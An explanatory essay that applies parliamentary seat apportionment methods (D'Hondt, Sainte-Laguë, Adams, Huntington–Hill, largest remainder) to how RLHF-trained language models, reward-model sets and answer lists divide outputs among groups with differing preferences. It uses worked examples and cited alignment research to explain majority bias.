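# Apportionment methods and majority bias in how AI models allocate their outputs

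## What does dividing seats in a parliament have to do with a model's answers?

Apportionment is the problem of turning fractional entitlements into whole numbers that add up to a fixed total. The best-known example is dividing seats in a legislature. A state with 4.4% of a country's people is entitled to 4.4 seats in a chamber of 100, but it must receive a whole number. Alexander Hamilton proposed a rule for the United States in 1791, and people have proposed several others in the two centuries since, some favoring large groups and some favoring small ones. AI systems face the same problem when they answer questions on which people disagree, because each view is held by some percentage of people, but a system can only give a whole number of replies.

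Suppose 1,000 people each pick the answer they would most like an AI system to give to a contested question. Between them they pick five different answers, and the system will reply ten times.

| Answer | People who prefer it | Preference share | Quota for ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 824 | 0.824 | 8.24 |
| B | 47 | 0.047 | 0.47 |
| C | 45 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| D | 43 | 0.043 | 0.43 |
| E | 41 | 0.041 | 0.41 |

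No system can deliver 8.24 replies or 0.47 of a reply. Rounding each figure to the nearest whole number gives A eight replies and the others none, which leaves two replies unassigned. Rounding every figure up would require thirteen replies. In *COMSOC Lecture 4*, the computer scientist Dominik Peters (2025) shows the same failure in a smaller case. Three equal states share one seat, so each has a claim to a third of it, but ordinary rounding gives all three nothing.

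So some group must get more than its exact entitlement and some group less, and this rounding affects small groups much more than large ones. Eight replies would give A 3% too few and nine would give it 9% too many, while B must get either no reply or one, which is more than double its entitlement. The four small groups together make up 17.6% of the people, and a poorly chosen rule can leave all of them without a reply. Depending on which classical method is used, A gets anything from six replies to all ten.

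In the table, a *preference share* is the fraction of a population that prefers a given answer. An *output* is one whole unit that a model delivers, either a reply, an item in a list, or a place in a set of reward models (discussed below). A group's *quota* is its share times the number of outputs. In Peters's notation, with populations p₁ to pₙ and h seats, the quota of group i is qᵢ = h · pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ). An *apportionment method* is a rule that takes the shares and the number h and returns whole numbers that sum to h. This definition doesn't require a parliament, and Peters's list of uses includes assigning trains to metro lines by passenger numbers, assigning teachers to schools by enrolment, and rounding percentages so that they add up to 100. Each of these uses divides a stock of identical units among claimants whose claims differ in strength, as does dividing ten reply slots among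 groups that prefer different answers.

### How a model comes to give the answers it gives

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability that the model answers A is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that amount to A. The probabilities of the different answers form the model's output distribution for that question. They are fractions, like the preference shares, and could in principle match them exactly, with 82.4% on A and 4.7% on B. Whole numbers arise only when the software draws an actual reply, which counts as one answer.

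Researchers who write about training call this distribution the *policy*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write it as π(y | x), the probability of reply y given prompt x, in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats alignment as a problem of voting theory.

Where do the probabilities come from? In pre-training, the developer fits the model to a huge body of human text, and the result tends to reproduce whatever patterns that text contains, including harmful ones. Developers then adjust it, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the simplest version in four steps:

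1. Human annotators rank or compare several outputs of the model.
2. Where more than one annotator has judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, which can assign a score to any possible output.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

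The annotators in step 1 often disagree. In three studies, annotators agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time, according to a survey that Peters (2024) quotes in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*.

A *reward model* is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number. The usual way to fit it is with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply y to reply y′ depends only on the gap between their scores. That chance is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. If the data contain just two replies and 82.4% of annotators prefer the first, the best-fitting gap is about 1.54. If annotators split evenly, the gap is zero.

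Step 4 then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting model, π_base, and the developer sets β to decide how strongly that movement is penalized. Halpern and colleagues point out that when β is large, the penalty is weak enough that even a small gap in reward can shift a great deal of probability.

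### Four places where shares become whole outputs

Fractions have to become whole outputs when a model gives one reply, replies to many users, or fills a list, and when a developer picks a small set of reward models or raters. Replies to many users form a series, so later replies can make up for earlier ones, while the other three are one-off decisions.

When a model gives a single reply to a single person, the quotas in the example are 0.824, 0.047, 0.045, 0.043 and 0.041. Only one of the five groups can get its answer, and a rule that goes by size picks A. That choice is hard to fault, because a 4.7% group can't get 4.7% of one reply except by drawing lots.

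A deployed model, however, answers the same question many times. Over 1,000 replies the quotas are 824, 47, 45, 43 and 41, which are whole numbers, so the replies can be divided in exact proportion. But if the system gives each reply separately to the largest group, A gets all 1,000 and the other groups get none of the 176 they are due. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Online Proportional Apportionment* that when an institution solves an apportionment problem repeatedly and rounds separately each time, a systematic bias can build up across the rounds. One of their cases is India's reservation policy, under which public institutions set aside fixed shares of posts for designated groups and then recruit in successive rounds.

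Peters describes the same build-up in RLHF. Suppose 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the developer combines the raters' rankings separately for each prompt, the 60% win every time, and every combined ranking advises against emojis. No single decision looks outrageous, but the preferences of 40% of raters are missing from the combined rankings before reward model training begins.

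A list is a one-off decision that can hold several answers. The reader sees the whole allocation, so they can notice a missing answer, which they can't do with a single reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* studies a similar problem, how to choose k comments to highlight under an online post. Platforms usually rank comments by a score, such as expected engagement, and take the top k. This doesn't guarantee that the comments cover more than one point of view, and neither does having a chatbot list its ten highest-scoring suggestions.

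Developers choose the reward models before any user has typed anything. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that a developer would ideally learn a separate reward function for every individual in society, but doing so for millions or billions of people would take too much computation. They therefore ask how to compress n people's rankings of possible outputs into k rankings, each standing for one reward function. One of their three fairness conditions says that if a group of people all put the same set of options on top, then at least (group size × k / n) of the k rankings, rounded down, must do so too. In apportionment terms, this is the group's quota rounded down. In the example with ten reward models, the condition guarantees eight to A's supporters and none to anyone else, because every other quota rounds down to zero, so two places are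 left open.

Rounding is needed only because each of the k rankings counts equally. A developer who could weight the reward models would need just five, one per answer, with weights of 0.824, 0.047 and so on. But if each reward model has one vote, the developer must round each answer's share to a whole number of models.

The same problem arises with raters, since a developer can pay only a limited number of them. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, observe that rater pools are typically convenience samples that over-represent some groups. They instead drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery, requiring it to match the adult population of the United States on seven attributes, such as age and religion, to within 10% of each category's share. Read strictly, that tolerance allows a category with 1% of the population between 1.305 and 1.595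 places, a range that contains no whole number. The panel is chosen once, but it affects every reply the finished model gives.

### Rounding, and objectives that never aimed at proportion

Suppose a system gives answer A nine times out of ten when A's quota is 8.24 replies. Rounding alone could account for the extra 0.76 of a reply. If the system instead gives A 900 times out of 1,000, A's quota is exactly 824, so rounding can't explain the 76 extra replies.

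This gives a rough way to tell whether majority bias comes from rounding or from the procedure that produced the outputs. A method that always rounds each group's quota up or down is never off by a whole output. In a five-way split, even the classical methods most generous to large groups stay within a few outputs of the quotas, however many outputs there are, so the error shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the total. If the excess instead grows in proportion to the number of outputs, the procedure did not allocate them in proportion to the groups' shares.

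RLHF as described above has no such aim, because neither the average reward nor the KL penalty includes a population's shares as a target. Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace this to an assumption in the standard methods, which treat conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one common truth. On that assumption, 824 votes out of 1,000 for A are strong evidence that A is right, and a model that answers A ten times out of ten is correct. The assumption is reasonable for some questions. Coyne argues that a majority label can be defensible when annotators are judging an objective fact, but that a percentage suits community standards better, because there the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion. He also describes a role in which annotators, as a representative sample of the public, have some authority of their own over what the system does. The comparison with parliament is close to literal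 for such a group, which he calls a "mini-legislature".

Proportion is only one of several aims among researchers who want models to reflect disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A system could cover every defensible position. It could argue faithfully from a priority it is given, such as access for people with limited mobility. Or it could match the population, so that if opinion splits 50/30/20, its answers do too. Only the last aim requires giving each position a quota. A reply that sets out answers A to E once each does very well on coverage, but it gives A one place in five when A's share is 82.4%.

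*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) calls the opposite failure "majority-default collapse", in which a model concentrates probability on one option even though the reference population gives substantial support to others. The paper reports no clear majority in 56.8% of the cases in GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national opinion surveys, and in 41.8% of those in a second dataset, VITAL. The five-answer example is therefore more lopsided than much of real opinion. When the largest group is only 30% or 40% of the population, a model that always gives that group's answer leaves out the views of most people.

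### How far the two literatures have met

Peters's 2024 article proposes proportional representation for several uses in AI, including RLHF. He cites earlier AI work that applied the idea to clustering, where it guarantees any large enough group of similar data points a nearby cluster centre. The article mentions apportionment as the usual way for parliaments to achieve proportionality, then turns to a more general model, from a study he wrote with Nikhil Chandak and Shashwat Goel, in which voters approve or reject options over a series of decisions. He calls the article informal and says much remains to be done. Preference datasets would have to record which annotator gave which judgment. Proportionality might be lost between the combined rankings and the trained model. It is also unclear what a proportional share means when annotators' preferences mix judgments of quality with taste.

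The link to apportionment is closer than the article suggests. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a summary of the research behind the proposal, describes apportionment as the simple case in which the options and everyone's approvals stay the same in every round. Ten replies to the same question fit that case because neither the options nor the approvals change between replies.

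Later work has developed parts of the idea. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) draws on proportional representation in voting for a training method called population-proportional alignment. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira showed that a small set of reward models can approximately reproduce how often people prefer one reply to another. According to a summary hosted by Carnegie Mellon University, a system can then sample among the resulting policies. The newest work, on ranking compression, dates from October 2026. Cembrano and colleagues start from apportionment theory and extend it to repeated decisions, with elections and public recruitment in mind.

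No paper yet seems to apply apportionment theory to alignment objectives as a whole. The survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues compares reward learning with the Borda count, a rule for ranking candidates, but does not discuss apportionment. Neither literature states whether a given training objective behaves like one of the classical seat-allocation methods, or which one, so the answer has to be derived from the definitions of the objective and the methods.

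## How do apportionment methods work, and which of them favour majorities?

Parliaments use two main kinds of apportionment method, divisor methods and largest remainder. Both start from the quotas, which for ten replies in the running example are 8.24, 0.47, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.41. A divisor method scales all the quotas by the same factor, chosen so that the rounded numbers add up to ten. Largest remainder rounds the unscaled quotas down, then gives the remaining replies, one each, to those with the largest fractional parts.

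### Divisor methods: finding a common divisor

With 1,000 people and ten replies, there is one reply per 100 people, so each group's quota is its size divided by 100. Janson (2011), in *Asymptotic Bias of Some Election Methods*, compares the divisor to the price of a seat. With a divisor of 100, A's 824 supporters get 8.24 replies. A divisor method rounds each group's figure to a whole number by a fixed rule, and raises or lowers the divisor until the rounded figures add up to ten.

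The D'Hondt method divides each total by a common divisor and always rounds down. With a divisor of 100, A gets eight replies and everyone else gets none. That leaves two replies unallocated, so the divisor has to be lowered. With a divisor of 80, A's quotient is 10.3, which rounds down to ten, and B's is 0.59, which rounds down to zero, so A gets all ten replies.

The Sainte-Laguë method rounds each quotient to the nearest whole number. With a divisor of 100, this also assigns only eight replies. With a divisor of 92, A's quotient is 8.96, which rounds to nine replies. B's is 0.51, which rounds up to one, so B gets the tenth reply. C's is 0.49, which rounds down to zero.

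The Adams method always rounds quotients up. With a divisor of 100, that would take thirteen replies, which is too many, so the divisor has to be larger. With a divisor of 150, A's quotient is 5.49, which rounds up to six replies, and the other four groups get one each.

| Method | Price that works | What A, B, C, D, E can afford | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 80 | 10.30, 0.59, 0.56, 0.54, 0.51 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
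| Sainte-Laguë | 92 | 8.96, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47, 0.45 | 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Adams | 150 | 5.49, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.27 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Usually a range of divisors works, and they all give the same allocation. For D'Hondt, any divisor from 75 to 82.4 works in this example.

Each of the three rules can be described by its *rounding point* r, the fractional part at which it starts rounding up. This is 0 for Adams, 1/2 for Sainte-Laguë and 1 for D'Hondt. Denmark uses a value in between, 1/3, for part of the distribution of its parliamentary seats.

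The Huntington–Hill method, which the United States has used for its House of Representatives since 1941, rounds a figure between n and n+1 up when it exceeds their geometric mean, √(n(n+1)), so the rounding point changes with the size of the figure. Between 8 and 9 the cutoff is 8.49, almost the same as Sainte-Laguë's, and between 1 and 2 it is 1.41. Between 0 and 1 it is zero, so a group with even one member gets an output, as under Adams. With a divisor of 140, A's figure is 5.89, which rounds up to six replies, and the four small groups get one each.

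### Divisor methods: one output at a time

The second form of the procedure starts with no outputs assigned and assigns them one at a time, so it doesn't need to search for a divisor. For each new output, it divides every group's size by r plus the number of outputs the group already has, and gives the output to the group with the highest result. *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods* (Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson, 2025) defines the whole family this way.

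D'Hondt uses the divisors 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sainte-Laguë uses 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, usually doubled to 1, 3, 5 because only the ratios matter. Huntington–Hill divides by √(a(a+1)), where a is the number of outputs the group already has. Its first divisor is zero, as is that of Adams. By convention, the result of dividing by zero counts as larger than any other number, so both methods give every group one output before giving any group a second.

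The two forms give the same result because each quotient is the common divisor at which a group gains another reply. Suppose this divisor starts very high and gradually falls. Under D'Hondt, A gains its first reply when the divisor reaches 824, its second at 412 and its third at 274.7, which are A's size divided by 1, 2 and 3. Giving each reply to the highest remaining quotient therefore follows the order in which the groups gain replies as the divisor falls.

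| A's next reply | Quotient under D'Hondt | Quotient under Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 824 | 824 |
| 2nd | 412 | 274.7 |
| 5th | 164.8 | 91.6 |
| 8th | 103 | 54.9 |
| 9th | 91.6 | 48.5 |
| 10th | 82.4 | 43.4 |

B's quotient for its first reply is 47 in both columns. Under D'Hondt, A's tenth quotient is still well above 47, so A gets all ten replies. Under Sainte-Laguë, A's quotients fall about twice as fast, and B's 47 is between A's ninth and tenth, so B gets one reply.

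So for ten replies, D'Hondt gives every output to the largest group, just as winner-take-all does. The two rules give the same result for up to 17 replies, because A's seventeenth quotient, 48.5, is still larger than B's first. The 18th reply goes to B, and by the 24th every group has one. In general, D'Hondt gives all N outputs to the largest group whenever that group is more than N times the size of the next one. Someone who saw a system answer A ten times in a row couldn't tell from those replies which rule it had used.

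The match depends on how lopsided the example is. In *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016) give an example with ten seats and four parties that win 6%, 7%, 39% and 48% of the vote. D'Hondt gives them 0, 0, 4 and 6 seats, and Sainte-Laguë gives them 1, 1, 4 and 4. Winner-take-all would give all ten to the 48% party. More than 40 countries use D'Hondt, a proportional method, for their legislatures. It shuts out a minority only when the minority is small compared with the number of outputs.

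The seat-by-seat form also produces an order, which some governments use. In Northern Ireland, for example, parties choose most ministries in the order set by D'Hondt. Jones and colleagues suggest thinking of a method that favours large groups as one that gives them their outputs earlier. In the running example, B's first reply comes second overall under Adams, tenth under Sainte-Laguë and eighteenth under D'Hondt.

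The paper also proves how the methods at the two extremes are related. The Adams sequence gives each group one output, then follows the D'Hondt sequence from its beginning. With ten replies and five groups, Adams therefore gives each group one reply and allocates the remaining five by D'Hondt, which gives them all to A.

### Largest remainder

The largest remainder method has two steps:

1. Give each group its quota rounded down.
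2. Sort the groups by the fraction that step 1 cut off, and give one extra output to each group from the top of that list until none are left.

Step 1 gives A eight replies and the others none. The fractions are 0.24 for A, 0.47 for B, 0.45 for C, 0.43 for D and 0.41 for E. The two remaining replies go to B and C, which have the largest fractions. The result is 8, 1, 1, 0, 0.

A has 824 supporters and B has 47, but A's size doesn't help it in step 2, because only the fractions count and B's is larger. A divisor method gives the larger group an advantage here, because reducing the number of supporters needed per reply by 10% adds almost a whole reply to A's share but only a twentieth of one to B's.

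We can compare the five results by their *total variation distance* from the true shares. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Here it is the fraction of outputs that would have to be reassigned to match the true shares exactly, if single outputs could be split.

| Method | Ten replies (A, B, C, D, E) | Total variation distance |
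|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.176 |
| D'Hondt | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.176 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.129 |
| Largest remainder | 8, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.108 |
| Huntington–Hill | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.224 |
| Adams | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.224 |

By this measure, the two methods that include every group are further from proportional than winner-take-all, because they give 40% of the replies to groups that make up 17.6% of the people. They may still produce the better list if the aim is to show the reader which views exist.

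Huntington–Hill and Adams happen to give the same result here, but they can differ. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner, 2020) includes an example in which all five methods give the largest party a different number of seats. Six parties compete for 20 seats and receive 79, 7, 6, 3, 2 and 1 of the 98 votes. The largest party's quota is 16.1 seats. It gets 14 seats under Adams, 15 under Huntington–Hill, 16 under largest remainder, 17 under Sainte-Laguë and 18 under D'Hondt.

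### Why the methods disagree

None of these rules is simply a mistake. Each one makes some measure of unfairness as small as possible, and Janson collects the results.

D'Hondt minimizes the largest over-representation, measured as the ratio of a group's replies to its quota. When A gets all ten replies, it has 1.21 times its quota. If B got one reply, it would have 2.13 times its quota, which is much worse by D'Hondt's measure, even though B's surplus would be only about half a reply and A's is 1.76. A proportional method can therefore give everything to one group, because even one output would over-represent a tiny group by a large factor.

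Adams's method does the reverse and makes the smallest ratio as large as possible. A group with no output has a ratio of zero, the lowest possible, so the method moves replies from A to other groups until every group has one. A ends up with 0.73 of its quota.

Sainte-Laguë minimizes the squared gap between what each person gets and their fair share, summed over everyone. With ten replies for 1,000 people, the fair share is 0.01 of a reply. Huntington–Hill minimizes a similar sum over replies, using the squared gap between the number of people each reply represents and the average, which is 100 in this example.

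Largest remainder minimizes the largest error, the sum of the errors and the sum of their squares, when errors are measured in number of outputs rather than relative to group size. So no division of ten replies among these five groups can have an error below the 0.108 in the table.

The best method therefore depends partly on what one counts as unfair. Someone who cares about the proportion of replies that are wrong will prefer the largest remainder method, while someone who mainly wants to avoid leaving a group with nothing will prefer Adams's method.

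### Two definitions of bias

A method can round in A's favour in one case and against A in the next, so any claim that it favours majorities needs a definition that covers many cases.

The first comes from the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young, and Jones and colleagues restate it. Method F favours large groups relative to method G if, for every set of group sizes and every total, switching from G to F never takes an output from a larger group while giving one to a smaller group. Among methods with a fixed rounding point r, a higher r always favours large groups relative to a lower one. In the running example, moving from Adams to Sainte-Laguë takes three replies from C, D and E and gives them to A. Moving from there to D'Hondt takes B's reply as well. Jones and colleagues note that D'Hondt and Adams are the extremes among all divisor methods, including those whose rounding point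 varies.

This definition is strict, but it only compares methods with each other. It doesn't identify which method is neutral or measure how much any group gains.

The second definition is *seat bias*, the average number of outputs that a group of a given size gets above or below its quota. Take m groups, a group with share p, and a divisor method with rounding point r. As the number of outputs grows, Janson proves that the average approaches

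(r − 1/2)(mp − 1).

For Sainte-Laguë the first factor is zero, so there is no bias for a group of any size. For D'Hondt the first factor is +1/2. A group gains if its share is above the average share 1/m and loses if it is below. For Adams the factor is −1/2 and the gains and losses change places. With five groups the dividing line is 20%, and the formula gives these figures:

| Group | Share | Bias under D'Hondt | Bias under Sainte-Laguë | Bias under Adams |
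|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.824 | +1.56 | 0 | −1.56 |
| B | 0.047 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.38 |
| C | 0.045 | −0.39 | 0 | +0.39 |
| D | 0.043 | −0.39 | 0 | +0.39 |
| E | 0.041 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |

D'Hondt rounds each group's figure down, so each group loses a fraction between 0 and 1, which averages half an output. This average is the same for large and small groups, so m groups lose m/2 outputs between them on average. To allocate those outputs, D'Hondt lowers the divisor, the number that each group's size is divided by. This raises each group's figure in proportion to its size, so a group with share p gets back p × m/2 outputs on average. Its average net gain is pm/2 − 1/2, which is the formula with r = 1.

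Flis, Slomczynski and Stolicki (2018), in *Pot and Ladle*, compare this to a shared meal. Each party puts the same amount of food into the pot and takes food out with a ladle proportional to its size, so small parties put in more than they get back.

The running example shows this if the total rises to 100 replies. At ten people per reply, D'Hondt rounds the quotas down to 82, 4, 4, 4 and 4, which leaves two replies over. It then lowers the number of people required per reply until both are assigned. A qualifies for its 83rd reply at 9.93 people and its 84th at 9.81, while B doesn't qualify for a fifth until 9.4. A therefore gets both spare replies, although B had the largest fraction left over.

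Under D'Hondt, a group's gain or loss depends on the number of groups as well as its size. With m groups, a group with half the population gains about (m − 2)/4 outputs, which is half an output with four groups and two outputs with ten. This gain therefore depends partly on how finely someone has divided the other views into groups. A very small group loses about half an output however many groups there are.

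Largest remainder is also unbiased for groups of any size. Rounding down takes half an output from each group on average, but the extra outputs then go to the groups with the largest fractions. A small group is as likely as a big one to have a large fraction, so each group gets back, on average, the half it lost.

### What the formula assumes

Janson keeps the shares fixed and averages over the total number of outputs, from 1 up to some very large number. He also assumes that the shares are *linearly independent over the rationals*, meaning that integer multiples of them never add up to zero unless all the multipliers are zero.

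Shares that come from counting people always break that assumption. For example, 47 times A's share minus 824 times B's share is zero. But Janson also proves that the formula holds for such shares under Adams, Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt. The errors then repeat in a pattern, and the average has to cover one full period. The period in the running example is 1,000, so A's average gain under D'Hondt across every total from 1 to 1,000 replies is exactly 1.56.

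For other rounding points, the formula can fail when the shares are simple fractions. If two groups have 2/3 and 1/3 of the population, every method with r strictly between 0 and 1 produces the same allocation and has no bias, but the formula predicts a bias for every r except 1/2.

In practice, an average is also a poor guide to a single list. Under D'Hondt, A gets 0.18 of a reply more than its quota when the total is one reply and 2.99 more when the total is 17. Flis and colleagues warn that results of this kind become accurate only slowly and may be of limited use for districts with 3 to 30 seats. A list of ten suggestions or a set of five reward models is in or near that range. Running the method on the actual shares is safer in such cases than relying on the formula, which is mainly useful for seeing who can expect to gain.

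Huntington–Hill's rounding point varies. For large totals, its cutoffs are so close to Sainte-Laguë's that the two methods almost always agree, and Janson shows that it too is unbiased in the limit. For groups entitled to about one output, its cutoffs are lower than Sainte-Laguë's, which helps small groups. People have argued for a century about which method is fairer to small states. Janson's approach doesn't settle this, because the answer depends mostly on how one measures bias for states with a single seat.

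### From ten outputs to a hundred

With 100 replies the quotas are 82.4, 4.7, 4.5, 4.3 and 4.1.

| Method | 100 replies (A, B, C, D, E) | A's gain or loss with 10 replies | A's gain or loss with 100 replies | Total variation distance with 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.76 | +17.6 | 0.176 |
| D'Hondt | 84, 4, 4, 4, 4 | +1.76 | +1.6 | 0.016 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 82, 5, 5, 4, 4 | +0.76 | −0.4 | 0.008 |
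| Largest remainder | 82, 5, 5, 4, 4 | −0.24 | −0.4 | 0.008 |
| Huntington–Hill | 82, 5, 5, 4, 4 | −2.24 | −0.4 | 0.008 |
| Adams | 81, 5, 5, 5, 4 | −2.24 | −1.4 | 0.015 |

D'Hondt gives A 1.76 replies too many out of 10 and 1.6 too many out of 100. The bias is a roughly fixed number of replies, so it shrinks as a fraction of the total, and A's share falls from 100% to 84%. With 1,000 replies, the quotas are whole numbers and every method in the table returns them exactly, so A's share falls to 82.4%.

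Winner-take-all keeps A's share at 100% however many replies there are. D'Hondt also gives A 100% with ten replies, but clearly less with 100.

Divisor methods also have a firm limit on the error in any single case. Janson proves that under D'Hondt a group can't get more than (m − 1)p outputs above its quota. For A that limit is 3.3 outputs, regardless of the total number of outputs. Under Sainte-Laguë, A can't be more than 1.74 outputs above or below its quota.

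However, the error shrinks only if one apportionment covers all the outputs. If a system apportions each batch of ten replies separately, the bias builds up, and after 100 batches D'Hondt has given A all 1,000 replies. Flis and colleagues describe the same effect in countries that run D'Hondt separately in each electoral district. Every district adds its own bias, so the national bias grows with the number of districts.

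An unbiased method doesn't solve this. Sainte-Laguë gives 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 in every batch, so after 1,000 replies A has 900, B has 100 and the other three groups have none. Its errors cancel out over different totals, but when the shares and total stay the same, it makes the same error in every batch. Largest remainder would also leave D and E with nothing, however many batches there were.

### How often the small group loses

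While the formula gives the size of the average error, Harrenstein and colleagues measured how often a small group does worse than a large one. They simulated one million elections with five parties and 100 seats, drawing each party's votes at random between 1 and 1,000. In each election, they checked whether the smallest or the largest party had fewer votes per seat. If a method is unbiased, the smallest party should have fewer votes per seat in about 50% of elections.

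| Method | Elections in which the smallest party paid less per seat than the largest |
|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 11.9% |
| Sainte-Laguë | 48.5% |
| Largest remainder | 48.5% |
| Huntington–Hill | 55.7% |
| Adams | 87.6% |

With a million elections, chance can shift these figures by only about 0.1 of a percentage point. The order agrees with the theory, and Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder are both close to neutral.

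The seat differences behind D'Hondt's 11.9% are small. In a typical election of this kind, the largest party has about a third of the vote and the smallest about a fifteenth. For those shares, Janson's formula predicts that the largest party gains a third of a seat out of 100 and the smallest loses a third of a seat. This is enough to decide most comparisons because ordinary rounding errors are also less than a seat. D'Hondt's preference for large parties is therefore consistent in the simulation, but modest when there are 100 seats to divide.

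The design also leaves out the most difficult cases, where a group's quota is so small that the rounding rule determines whether it appears at all. With 100 seats and five parties of random size, the smallest party usually has a quota of several seats. In the running example, four of the five groups are entitled to less than half an output.

### How large must a group be to get one output?

A small group may care more about being sure of at least one output than about averages. Janson (2018), in *Thresholds Quantifying Proportionality Criteria for Election Methods*, gives the share above which a group is certain to get one, whatever the sizes of the other groups. With N outputs, this share is 1/(N + 1) for both D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë, or 9.1% for ten outputs. No method that treats equal groups alike can guarantee an output to a group with a smaller share, because if eleven equal groups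 compete for ten outputs, at least one must get none.

The two methods have the same threshold, even though only one favours large groups, because Janson allows any number of groups. With only five groups, the thresholds differ, and the difference can be calculated from the quotients.

Under D'Hondt, a group that gets none of the N outputs can have a share p of at most 1/(N + 1), however many groups there are. Any other group that gets s outputs must have a share of at least s × p, because otherwise its quotient for the last of them would have been lower than the first group's quotient, p. The other groups hold all N outputs, so their shares add up to at least N × p. Those shares can't add up to more than 1 − p, so p is at most 1/(N + 1).

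Under Sainte-Laguë, if a small group with share p gets none of the N outputs, a group with s outputs must have a share of at least (2s − 1) × p. The worst case for the small group is when each of the other m − 1 groups has at least one output. Their shares then add up to at least (2N − m + 1) × p, so p is at most 1/(2N − m + 2). For five groups and ten outputs, that is 1/17, or 5.9%.

With five groups, the largest remainder method never leaves a group more than 0.8 of an output below its quota, so a group with a quota above 0.8 always gets at least one output.

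| Method | Share that guarantees one of 10 outputs, five groups | Share that guarantees one of 100 outputs, five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| D'Hondt | more than 9.1% | more than 0.99% |
| Largest remainder | more than 8% | more than 0.8% |
| Sainte-Laguë | more than 5.9% | more than 0.51% |
| Adams, Huntington–Hill | any share | any share |

A group too small for these guarantees can still receive an output. Under Sainte-Laguë, B gets one of the ten replies with only 4.7% of the population, because C, D and E together hold another 12.9% but get no replies. Under Adams and Huntington–Hill, the guarantee requires at least as many outputs as groups.

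With 100 outputs, the share a group needs to receive at least one is about half as large under Sainte-Laguë as under D'Hondt. Under winner-take-all, adding outputs doesn't lower this threshold.

The comparison can go the other way for the share a group needs to guarantee several outputs. If there can be any number of groups, a group is guaranteed k of N outputs when its share exceeds k/(N + 1) under D'Hondt or (2k − 1)/(N + k) under Sainte-Laguë. For five outputs out of ten, it needs more than 45.5% under D'Hondt and more than 60% under Sainte-Laguë. By this standard D'Hondt is more proportional, even though it is the biased method. Janson concludes that no single criterion defines proportionality.

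The 60% figure means Sainte-Laguë can leave a clear majority with a minority of the outputs. Suppose 59% of people prefer one answer and the other 41% are split evenly among six other answers. With ten outputs to allocate, Sainte-Laguë gives the majority four and each of the six small groups one. Largest remainder gives the majority six, and D'Hondt gives it eight.

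## Why can no method satisfy every reasonable demand?

The largest remainder method favours neither large nor small groups on average, and no method gets closer to the quotas. The United States adopted it by law for dividing House seats in 1850 and effectively abandoned it about fifty years later. By then officials had found that a state could lose a seat because the House had grown, or lose one to a state that was growing more slowly.

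Such discoveries led mathematicians to write down what a sensible method should never do. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) defines three demands.

The *quota rule* requires every group to get its quota rounded down or rounded up. In the running example, A's quota for ten replies is 8.24, so A must get eight or nine, and each small group must get none or one. The rule combines *lower quota*, under which no group gets less than its quota rounded down, and *upper quota*, under which no group gets more than its quota rounded up.

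*House monotonicity* requires that no group loses an output when the total rises by one and the groups stay the same size.

*Population monotonicity* compares two groups at two times. A group that has grown or stayed the same size must not lose outputs while a group that has shrunk or stayed the same size gains them. The total number of outputs may differ between the two times, so any method that meets this demand also meets house monotonicity. If the total rises while every group stays the same size, and one group loses an output, another must gain one, which violates population monotonicity.

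### Which methods break the quota rule

In the running example, D'Hondt gives A all ten replies, one more than its upper quota. Adams gives A six, two fewer than its lower quota. Longer lists don't fix this, and with 100 replies both methods still miss A's quota by more than one.

The United States used the D'Hondt method until the 1830s. After the 1830 census, New York had a quota of 38.59 seats and received 40 (Young, 2004, *Fairness in Apportionment*).

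D'Hondt and Adams each break only one half of the quota rule. Lowering the divisor under D'Hondt can only raise a group's allocation from its lower quota, and raising the divisor under Adams can only reduce it from its upper quota. In *The Theory of Apportionment*, Balinski and Young (1980) state that D'Hondt is the only population-monotone method that always respects lower quota, and Adams the only one that always respects upper quota.

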